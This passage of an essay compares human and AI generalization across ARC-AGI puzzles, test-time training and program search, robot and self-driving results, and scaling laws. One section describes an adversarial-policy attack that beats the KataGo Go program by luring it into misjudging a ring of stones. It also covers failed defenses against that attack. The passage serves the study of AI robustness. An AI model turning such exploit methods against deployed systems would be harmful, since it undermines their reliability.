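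The games are also simpler than most places where people learn. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who sees a key turn the container once can rely on it doing so again. If the key worked only 80% of the time, one failure would be weak evidence about whether the player had the right idea, and learning the rule would take more tries. The games also wait for the player to move, and every level has a definite way to win. At work, people often have to decide what would count as success before they can aim for it. ARC Prize itself mentions the fixed rules and goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

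Within these limits, the result is strong evidence against the claim that people are better at learning unfamiliar things. The games were meant to measure that ability, and under the fairer condition, the best models succeed far more often than people and need fewer actions than the people who succeed. Any remaining case for the claim has to be based on messier tasks, or on how much training the models needed beforehand.

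ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4. According to Faisal, it should launch in the first quarter of 2027 and will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", using tasks that need new ideas instead of known ones. Most people can work out a small game some of the time, but many rarely invent anything, so ordinary testers may also fail the new tasks. If they do, a model's low score will no longer be evidence of a human advantage.

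## Is computing more at test time a form of generalizing?

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't limit how much a model computes between moves, and much of the progress on the older grid puzzles also came from systems that compute a lot on each puzzle. Some train further on the puzzle before answering it, and others write and test many possible solutions. How much we can learn from the ARC results about the human advantage depends partly on whether this counts as generalizing or as a substitute for it.

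### Training on a single puzzle

Test-time training means updating a model's parameters on the task at hand before it answers. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC-AGI-1 with small versions of Meta's Llama, which they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. For each test puzzle, the system goes through these steps:

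1. It leaves one example out. If the puzzle has three solved examples, the system hides the answer to one and keeps the other two as examples. Doing this with each in turn gives three practice puzzles, or six if the order of the two remaining examples also varies.
2. It makes altered copies by rotating, flipping or recoloring every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way. There are eight ways to rotate or flip a square, so six practice puzzles become 48. Recoloring produces more, up to a limit of 250.
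3. It trains a small set of added parameters to predict the hidden answers, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
4. It solves the real puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions, then reverses the change in each answer.
5. It votes. The three most common answers from each kind of version go into a final count, and the system submits the top two, because ARC allows two tries.

The system then starts fresh on the next puzzle. The altered copies add no facts about a puzzle. Using them only assumes that the puzzle's rule would still work sideways or in other colors. This assumption is fairly safe because all the grids change together. If squares fall to the bottom in the original, they slide to the same side in every grid of a rotated copy, so the copy is still a consistent puzzle.

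On a sample of 80 puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved about six times as many with test-time training as without it. Akyürek and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change to the method | Puzzles solved, compared with the full method |
|---|---|
| No altered copies | 55% fewer |
| Training on single examples instead of practice puzzles | 38% fewer |
| One shared update for all the puzzles | 24% fewer |
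| No training on the answers to the visible examples | About 10% fewer |

The biggest loss came from removing the altered copies, which contain knowledge that the researchers had supplied.

On all 400 public puzzles, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combined with another team's model and program writer, the method reached 61.9%, close to the average person's 60.2%. The best person scored 97.8%. On hidden puzzles, the combined system scored 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, but they had also chosen their settings using the public puzzles.

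### Writing programs and testing them

Inference-time search means generating and checking many candidate solutions, or reasoning at length, before answering. On the grid puzzles, a candidate is often a short program that turns one grid into another. The system prompts a language model to write a program, runs it on the solved examples and compares the results with the correct grids. It then returns the errors to the model and prompts it for a better version. After several rounds, the system runs the most successful program on the test grid.

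In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt reached about 50% on ARC-AGI-1 by sampling many Python programs from GPT-4o and keeping those that reproduced the examples. GPT-4o alone scored 9% on the public puzzles. Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its best programs over several generations and scored 53.6%, according to *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. A later version evolved plain English instructions instead of Python programs. With Grok-4, it scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

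Search can be expensive. The company Poetiq built a system that has a model write code, runs it, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Models can also reason for much longer than a puzzle requires. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that took Gemini 3 Pro only 96.

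### Why search needs a checker

Suppose a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The chance that at least one program is correct is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 99.4% for 100. If something can recognize the correct program, a system that makes 100 attempts will nearly always succeed, even though the model nearly always fails on a single attempt.

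Without a checker, the system has no way to identify the correct program among its attempts. Picking one at random is still right only 5% of the time, however many attempts there are. Voting helps if the correct answer is the most common one. But suppose the same wrong answer turns up in 20% of attempts. The correct answer may get the most votes by chance among five attempts, but it almost never will among a thousand, so in this case more computation makes the final answer worse.

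Most real checkers are somewhere in between. The solved examples in an ARC puzzle reject most wrong programs but not all of them. For example, "draw six cells" can pass when the real rule is to draw a line to the edge. If p is the share of programs that are correct and f is the share of wrong programs that pass anyway, then:

chance that a passing program is correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 5% and f at 1%, this is 84%. On a harder puzzle where only one program in a thousand is correct, the same checker gives 9%. More attempts will find a passing program sooner, but they won't improve either figure. To improve them, the system needs a better checker or a model whose first guesses are more likely to be correct, which again means a better prior.

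The attempts aren't really independent either, because a model that misunderstands a puzzle tends to misunderstand it every time. If its chance of success is zero, more attempts won't help.

### From o3 to the 2026 contest

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. The ARC Prize Foundation first estimated the cost of the smaller run at about $20 per puzzle and later at about $200. The larger run used 172 times as much computation but only about halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Either the extra attempts repeated the same mistakes, or the system often failed to pick the right one. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

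The foundation's yearly contest limits computing, so entrants can't buy a better score this way. Entries run without internet access on four modest graphics processors and have at most 12 hours for 240 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. That is three minutes per puzzle, compared with about five for people. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. Two NVIDIA researchers trained its 4-billion-parameter model on many artificial puzzles, and the model was trained again on each test puzzle.

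In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The computing budget was essentially the same in both years, so more computation at test time can't explain the rise from 24% to 91%. The entrants must have prepared their systems better beforehand or made much better use of the three minutes.

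Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe another 2026 entry that shows both effects. They began with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens before answering. ARC Prize had tested it without the contest's time limit, and it scored 22.8% with little reasoning and 42.4% with a lot. Under the limit, an early version of the entry scored 26.81%. Nguyen and Trinh then gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second, enforced a cap on the reasoning, and had the model write a program after each answer that could be checked against the examples. The score rose to 44.03%, mostly because of these changes rather than extra training, so the changes mainly recovered the points lost to the time limit. A larger model with a tool for checking programs scored 56.67%.

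They also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, throwing out any that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve. Training an improved version of NVARC's model on these puzzles didn't help, but further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. The artificial puzzles may not have helped because they looked different from the real ones. Their output grid had the same shape as the input in only about 10% of examples, compared with about 70% in the public test puzzles. If that is the reason, the model showed only near transfer.

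### Solvers that start with almost nothing

Most of these systems start with a model trained on a large part of the internet, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from knowledge gained in training and how much from computation. Some researchers have tested this by removing that knowledge.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes furthest. It has about 76,000 parameters, starts from random ones on every puzzle, and never trains on any other puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, counting both the rule and any corrections the rule needs:

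description length = length of the rule + length of the corrections

Suppose a puzzle has three output grids, each with 100 cells in ten colors. Writing out one grid cell by cell takes about 332 bits, so all three take about 1,000, while a rule that produces all three might take only 200. A 100-bit rule that gets only two right is longer overall, because writing out the third grid brings the total to 432 bits. This preference for short descriptions is an inductive bias, and it partly substitutes for the pretraining that other systems use. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on one gaming graphics card.

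The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, does train on other ARC puzzles. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It uses the extra computation to revise one answer instead of generating many.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
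| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Unnamed model reported by Faisal (2026) | 76 million parameters | | 35.69% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the model with the last score beat NVARC's winning score of the year before, despite being about 50 times smaller and trained from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half and matched the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

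Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for rules that compress the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor, for a small fraction of a cent. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% in the contest, so the two systems probably solve partly different puzzles.

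How a system represents the grid matters too. A language model receives it as a line of numbers, so two cells that touch vertically can be 30 places apart. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the puzzle as turning one picture into another, which keeps neighboring cells next to each other. A standard vision network trains only on ARC data, then trains again on each test puzzle. Several such networks combined solved about 60% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, as many as an average person.

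None of these solvers needed internet text, and several needed very little computation. But each relies on prior information that suits the puzzles, which comes from a bias toward short descriptions, pattern detectors, a picture format or practice puzzles. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles require. Computation seems to work here by making extensive use of a small, suitable prior.

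### Uses beyond puzzles

Competitive programming also provides a good checker, because a program either passes the tests or fails them. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained a model on 22,000 programming problems, which raised its score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 130 to 291 points. Search, in which the model repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions, added slightly more than training had and raised the score to 468, enough for a gold medal. A larger system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, the best of whom scored 498.27.

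Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. On hard problems, it uses test-time training: it generates a great many variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs that pass the check (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. This took two to three days per problem, whereas students get four and a half hours for three problems. A mathematician who is stuck also tries special cases first, but far fewer.

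Test-time training can work without a checker. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had a model keep training on a long document as it read, by predicting each next token and comparing the prediction with the actual text. The model stores some of what it reads in its parameters, so it can predict later text well while looking back at only the most recent part of the document.

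Akyürek and colleagues also tested test-time training on 27 language and reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples each. It raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. It helped a lot on some tasks with clear patterns, such as matching brackets, but lowered accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. They suggest that step-by-step calculation benefits less because their method trains the model to give the answer directly.

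### Does it count as generalizing?

Under the usual definition, computing more at test time is a form of generalizing. The answers to the hidden puzzles weren't in the training data, and a system that works out a rule from three examples has learned from only three, however long it takes. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by priors and experience but doesn't include computation.

People also spend several minutes on an ARC puzzle, trying ideas on the examples and dropping those that fail. It would be odd to call this generalizing when a person does it but brute force when a machine does. Denying the machine extra computation at test time would also repeat a flaw of the image experiments that allowed people only a glance.

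Cost is a weaker objection than it was with o3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against cost per task and treats efficiency as part of intelligence. This is reasonable, since a system that tried every possible grid would eventually find the right one without understanding anything. But the 2026 contest winner needed only about three minutes per puzzle on modest hardware, far less computation than trying every grid would take.

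The more serious objection is that these systems may depend on someone supplying a way to check their answers. ARC puzzles come with solved examples, programming contests with tests, and formal proofs with software that verifies them. Someone planning a friend's birthday party has no such check and must judge in advance whether the friend would enjoy it. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that reasoning systems could reliably automate a kind of task if the model had enough knowledge of the field and could get a signal of whether its answers were right. If a system succeeds only where somebody has supplied that signal, the signal may be replacing some of the judgment a person would use.

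They add that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. This seems overstated, given how much Dubey and colleagues' players slowed down once their prior knowledge stopped helping. People also depend on checkers more than they may realize, as when a cook tastes the soup or a programmer runs the code. But people can often invent a rough check when nobody provides one, and the ARC contest doesn't test that ability.

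People also keep what they learn. Akyürek and colleagues' system makes a separate update for each puzzle, and sharing one update across puzzles made it worse. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether stored experience helps an agent built on the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had already seen, the agent spent 37% less than a copy with its memory wiped. On new puzzles it saved nothing. This is an early result from one model, and the puzzles are designed to have little in common, so people might not improve much on new ones either. But people who practice usually expect to get better at more than the exercises, and these results show little sign of that so far.

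### The traps that search misses in Go

Go programs can check who has won with certainty, because the rules determine it, and they search through a great many possible moves. They have been far better than any person for years. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The attacker isn't good at Go. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Human players learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help.

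Letting KataGo search more made the attack less successful but didn't remove the weakness. The rules settle who has won only at the end of a game, and a search usually stops well before that, so KataGo relies on its neural network to judge how good a position is. If the network misjudges rings, it misjudges most of the positions the search looks at, and the extra computation mostly repeats the error. The programs that write code for ARC puzzles have the same problem when a wrong rule happens to fit every example.

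Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the trap, trained it over many rounds against new attackers, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

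The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the attackers could practice against a fixed opponent for as long as they needed. Nobody has done that to a human champion, who might have blind spots too. But a strong player who lost to the ring trap once would probably watch for rings of any shape afterward. The Go programs trained on many examples of the trap and still lost to new versions of it, which is a clear case of learning the examples without the general idea.

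## What do movement, driving and robots show?

Most of the tests so far took place on a screen, but people also learn to move in a physical world that keeps changing, where a suitcase turns out to be empty or a hired van has heavy brakes. When researchers teach people a new movement in the laboratory, some of that learning carries over surprisingly little. We might expect people's advantage over AI to be especially large in movement if evolution gave them a strong prior for it, as Sutskever thinks it may have.

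### Reaching against a force

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a robot arm and move it to targets 10 centimeters away. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on how the hand was moving. If x is the hand's sideways speed and y its forward speed, in meters per second, the forces in newtons were:

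sideways force = −10.1x − 11.2y

forward force = −11.2x + 11.1y

When the hand moved straight forward at half a meter per second, for example, the robot pushed it sideways with 5.6 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-liter bottle of water. People's first movements were badly bent. Over about 1,000 movements, their paths became almost as straight as they had been without the force. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the hand veered the other way, roughly mirroring the first mistakes, because people had learned to predict the force and push against it.

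They had practiced only in an area to their right. When they reached in an area to their left, where they had never felt the force, their hands still veered, so they can't simply have memorized which force went with which position.

The learning spreads much less from one direction to another. Rezazadeh and Berniker (2019), in *Force field generalization and the internal representation of motor learning*, divided 80 people into eight groups. Each group practiced against a force in one direction and then reached in the other seven. In the tests, the robot held the hand to a straight channel and measured how hard the person pushed on its walls. A score of 1 meant that the push would have canceled the force exactly, and 0 meant no push at all. The benefit was mostly limited to nearby directions, and earlier studies had usually found that it reached no more than 45 degrees. A common way to describe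 this is a bell curve:

score = A × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the angle between the new direction and the practiced one, A is the score in the practiced direction, and σ sets how far the learning spreads. If A were 0.8 and σ were 30 degrees, the score would fall to 0.26 at 45 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees.

This may not be poor generalization, because someone who has felt a force in only one direction has no good reason to assume that the same rule applies in others. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's participants had practiced in all eight directions, which may be why their learning looked much broader.

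### Practice that varies

People can learn something more general if their practice varies enough. In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) changed how hand movements appeared on a display. With a 60-degree rotation, for instance, a hand moving straight ahead appeared to move at a slant. One group made 800 reaches, and every eight reaches the rotation changed to a random angle between −90 and +90 degrees. The angles averaged zero, so a learner that only picked up the average would have learned nothing. A control group made similar reaches without any rotation.

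Both groups then faced a fixed rotation of +60 degrees, and the group with varied practice learned it faster. This could have been because some of the angles they had practiced were close to 60. Braun and colleagues therefore gave a third group the same number of 60-degree rotations, but mixed them with random combinations of rotating, stretching and slanting. This group did worse than the group that had practiced only rotations. Experience with 60-degree rotations wasn't enough, so learning that the change would be some kind of rotation must have helped.

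The varied practice also made it easier to switch. When the rotation changed to −60 degrees, the control group did worse than it had on +60, because the earlier learning interfered. The group that had practiced many rotations had much less interference.

Braun and colleagues call this structural learning. It resembles the training of Lake and Baroni's network on languages whose words kept changing meaning, and it has a similar limit. *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible* reports that the benefit is specific to the kind of change people have practiced, and that it comes from re-aiming, which people can do deliberately. The learned expectation can also mislead people. In a three-dimensional version of the task, those who had practiced horizontal rotations also made unhelpful horizontal corrections when they met a vertical rotation.

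### Working out which situation you are in

One possible mechanism behind both results is context inference, which means working out which of several known situations applies. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that the brain keeps a separate memory for each situation and combines them according to how likely each situation is:

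force used = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × force remembered for it)

Suppose a full milk carton takes 10 newtons to lift and an empty one takes 1. Someone who is 80% sure that the carton is full will use 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 newtons, and if it is empty, it will fly upward. If the person is then only 10% sure that the next carton is full, they will use 1.9 newtons. Their behavior has changed a lot after one mistake, but their memories of full and empty cartons are the same. Heald and colleagues call this apparent learning. In proper learning, the memories change, or the person forms a new one because none of the old ones fits.

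To test this, they had eight people make 125 reaches against a push to one side and then 15 against the opposite push, which brought their behavior almost back to normal. When the first push then returned for just two reaches, people resisted it again, and they kept doing so to some extent for the rest of the experiment. A standard theory, in which one fast and one slow memory fade, predicts that this recovery would disappear quickly. The new theory fitted six of the eight people better.

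Heald and colleagues developed the theory to explain other findings, but we can extend it to these. A person reaching in an unpracticed direction is less sure that the same force applies, so they use only part of what they remember. Someone who has met a hundred different rotations expects another change, so they give up the old rotation quickly. The theory less easily explains why practicing rotations helped more than practicing a mixture that included the same rotations. People probably also learn what the situations have in common.

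*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes one competing model, which also updates several internal estimates in parallel. A review, *Structuring the World*, argues that managing memories by context lets people keep learning in a way that today's AI can't match. None of these laboratory experiments tested a machine, so they help explain the human ability but don't show how large the advantage over AI is.

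### Robots with unfamiliar objects

Robots can now be tested on much the same question. Many of the latest ones run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera pictures, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs commands for the motors. Training usually goes like this:

1. Developers start with a model pretrained on pictures and text, which can already recognize a sponge and knows what people do with it.
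2. People operate robots by remote control to do chores, and the developers record the pictures, joint positions and commands.
3. The developers train the model on these demonstrations to reproduce the operator's next commands.

They hope that learning from the first step will transfer to the third, so that the robot can pick up a kind of sponge that no operator picked up. To encourage this, some developers also mix web data into the robot training, as the developers of π0.5 did, according to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026).

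*π0.5* (2025) reports tests of the π0.5 model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. The model consistently succeeded at putting things in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. This is a much harder test than moving a cup across the same laboratory table, but three homes is a small sample, and these chores leave a fair amount of room for error.

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared how well four systems cleaned a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzipped a bag and folded shorts.

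| System | Success in familiar conditions | Success with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | about 72% | about 58% |
| ACT, which learns only from demonstrations of the task | 48% | 5% |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | about 13% | 6–7% |

π0 was the most robust as well as the most successful, and it lost only about 5 points when the objects merely moved to new positions. It is tempting to credit broad pretraining, since ACT had none and its success rate fell by 88%. But OpenVLA and RDT-1B had also been pretrained on a lot of robot data and could hardly do the chores at all, so the amount of pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

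Other tests show the same wide range. In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026), the success rates of ACT and the small model TinyVLA fell almost to zero when the background changed and extra objects were added. In *VLA^2* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that success rates also dropped significantly when objects had textures or descriptions that weren't in the training data. They raised OpenVLA's success rate on their hardest tests by 44.2% when they built extra software around it instead of training a new model from scratch.

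The best recent result comes from *Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026). Its model, VLAct, had an extra stage of pretraining that a comparison model lacked. On familiar short tasks with one arm, VLAct scored 92.5% and the comparison model 77.5%. On long tasks outside the training data, the scores were 82.5% and 47.5%. Some of these tests replaced the training objects with a toy chicken and a pepper. The extra training helped most where conditions were unfamiliar, as we would expect if it improved generalization. But each model had only ten tries per task, and scores on the long tasks included credit for each completed step, so 82.5% doesn't mean the robot finished 82.5% of them.

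These scores come from different robots and chores, so they don't form a trend. But they show that a robot's robustness depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and that the better models of 2025 and 2026 no longer fail every time an object changes.

### Could a person do better with the same robot?

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that hardware problems unrelated to learning, such as a clumsy gripper or badly placed cameras, don't explain why robots controlled by AI still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. A person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. If the same machine does the job when a person controls it, the hardware can't be what is stopping the AI.

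This seems right for any chore that operators can complete, and the training data includes many such chores. Every successful demonstration of folding shorts, for example, shows that the robot's motors and gripper are good enough for that task.

It is weaker as a comparison of how fast people and machines learn. The operator already knows how to fold shorts and only has to learn the controls, which is a bit like adapting to a rotated cursor. The model has to learn the controls and much of the chore. A fairer test would take a model that can already fold shorts with one robot, move it to a robot with different arms, and count the hours until it could fold them again. Some people would still expect the person to learn faster, but probably not a million times faster.

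Patel also suggests that better learning is all that separates us from an endless supply of useful robots. If that were so, companies could already put those robots to work by hiring remote operators in low-wage countries. A robot that can fold shorts still isn't worth operating if it is slow, expensive or often broken, so hardware probably still limits how useful robots are, even when they can do the task.

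### How much practice does a driver need?

Driving is the most popular example of fast human learning. People who use it usually say a teenager learns to drive in 10 to 30 hours, and Patel says about 20. By comparison, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, according to Knoche. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours.

The gap is much smaller if we count everything the teenager experienced before learning to drive. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours, so Tesla's fleet has had around 3,600 times as much experience, rather than 17 million times. That agrees with Patel's estimate that the gap is still at least three or four orders of magnitude with childhood included. Both figures are rough, because most hours of childhood have little to do with driving and most highway miles teach a car nothing new.

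A fair comparison also has to be at the same level of skill, and a teenager who has just passed the test after 20 hours of practice isn't a very good driver. New drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced ones, which is why many places don't let them drive at night or carry several friends at first. They improve over years of driving, which the 20 hours leave out. The companies are also aiming much higher than a new driver's level, and nobody outside them knows how little data they would need just to match one.

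### Safe on average

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in 15 American cities, already seem to drive more safely than the average adult. By the company's own count, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

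The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

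But on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities too.

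The crash figures are consistent with the ban, because a car can have a low average crash rate and still handle a rare situation badly. Suppose a car meets 100 closures per million miles and drives into five of them, while people would drive into one in a thousand. The car would be entering closures 50 times as often as people do. But if only one entry in 50 ends in a crash, these mistakes add 0.1 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38, still 66% below the human rate. The numbers for closures are invented, but they show why millions of safe miles are weak evidence that a car handles closures well.

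Waymo's point that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing in the recent incidents isn't very reassuring. Even if half of all such entries ended in a collision, three cars would all avoid a collision one time in eight. The cars also run the same software, so others are likely to repeat one car's mistake, as may have happened near Burlingame.

It is harder to say whether people generalize better here. They also drive into roadworks, especially when drunk or distracted, and without a comparable rate for people we can't tell how much worse the cars are. The strongest evidence against Waymo seems to be that the problem came back after it had been corrected. A taxi driver who got into trouble for this in May would probably be careful around any arrangement of cones by November. The recurrence is a little like the Go programs' losses to a new version of the ring trap after they had trained on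 it, although we don't know what Waymo changed after May.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the averages include many miles driven by versions that no longer exist. He also notes that remote staff step in when a car has trouble (Sataua). Some of the cars' ability to cope with unusual situations therefore comes from people.

### Why do the cars need so much data?

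Knoche thinks the main reason is probably the size of the network that has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a large language model typically runs on a group of processors with about 70 times as much. A parameter stored in a compact form takes 4 bits, or half a byte, so the car's computer has room for at most 32 billion parameters. The brain has about 4,700 times as many synapses. Larger networks generally need less data, so a company that can't make its network larger needs more miles of driving.

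Knoche also rules out a lack of simulated practice as the reason self-driving cars need so much data. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulations of traffic, and Waymo's has covered billions of simulated miles. The simulator can be as large as the company likes, since it stays in a data center, and only the network that steers has to fit in the car.

But the steering network doesn't have to learn in the car either. If size were the only obstacle, a company could train an enormous network in a data center on a few dozen hours of driving, have it drive millions of simulated miles, and train the small steering network to copy it. The small network might lose some of the skill, but the company would need far less real driving. No company seems to have managed this, which suggests that size isn't the only obstacle.

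This is close to Byrnes's argument that no known general-purpose algorithm could train on 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes rejects in advance the excuses that the car's computer is too small or that computing costs too much. Knoche disagrees with the argument, and gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times more memory than a Tesla has.

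Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours. That is nearly 600 times as much practice as Byrnes's 30 hours, but less than a fifth of the hours a teenager has been awake. If Knoche is right, such a system would need less experience in total than a person does. It still wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge, which is to learn driving quickly by using experience of other things.

Nobody has built such a system, which is reasonable evidence for Byrnes's view. It isn't conclusive, because training a network this way would be a large and risky project for a company that already has a working car. Vision-language-action models are a modest attempt at the same approach for housework, using pictures and text from the web instead of childhood experience. π0.5 can do chores in a home it has never seen, but only after training on many demonstrations of them.

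## Is scaling narrowing the gap?

Knoche's explanation of why self-driving cars need so much data relies on the finding that larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss. If that pattern continued far enough, a network the size of a brain might learn from as little data as a person does. Researchers have measured the pattern well enough to estimate how much scaling could reduce the data needed.

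### How much data could an infinitely large model save?

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the loss they ended up with. Researchers call this kind of formula a scaling law, and this one usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, one of the models:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, a and b are constants, with a about 0.34 and b about 0.28. The original models' parameter counts are in some doubt, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the constants hardly change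 under three ways of counting parameters.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best split, called compute-optimal, is the one where 1% more parameters would help as much as 1% more data:

a × A ÷ Nᵃ = b × B ÷ Dᵇ

The parameter term is then b ÷ a times the data term, and the two add up to (B ÷ Dᵇ) × (a + b) ÷ a. If the model grows without limit, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can rise to the old total without making the loss any worse. Calling the smaller amount of data D′:

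B ÷ D′ᵇ = (B ÷ Dᵇ) × (a + b) ÷ a

D ÷ D′ = ((a + b) ÷ a)^(1/b) = (0.62 ÷ 0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the law and got a similar a (0.3478) but a noticeably larger b (0.3658). With those constants, the model would need 7.1 times less data.

Patel did the same calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and got a factor of about ten. He added that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This seems right, because for a compute-optimal model the factor can't exceed e^(1/a), however small b is, and that limit is about 19 when a is 0.34. For the factor to reach 100,000, a would have to be below 0.09, about a quarter of its measured value.

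### Does the brain's size explain its efficiency?

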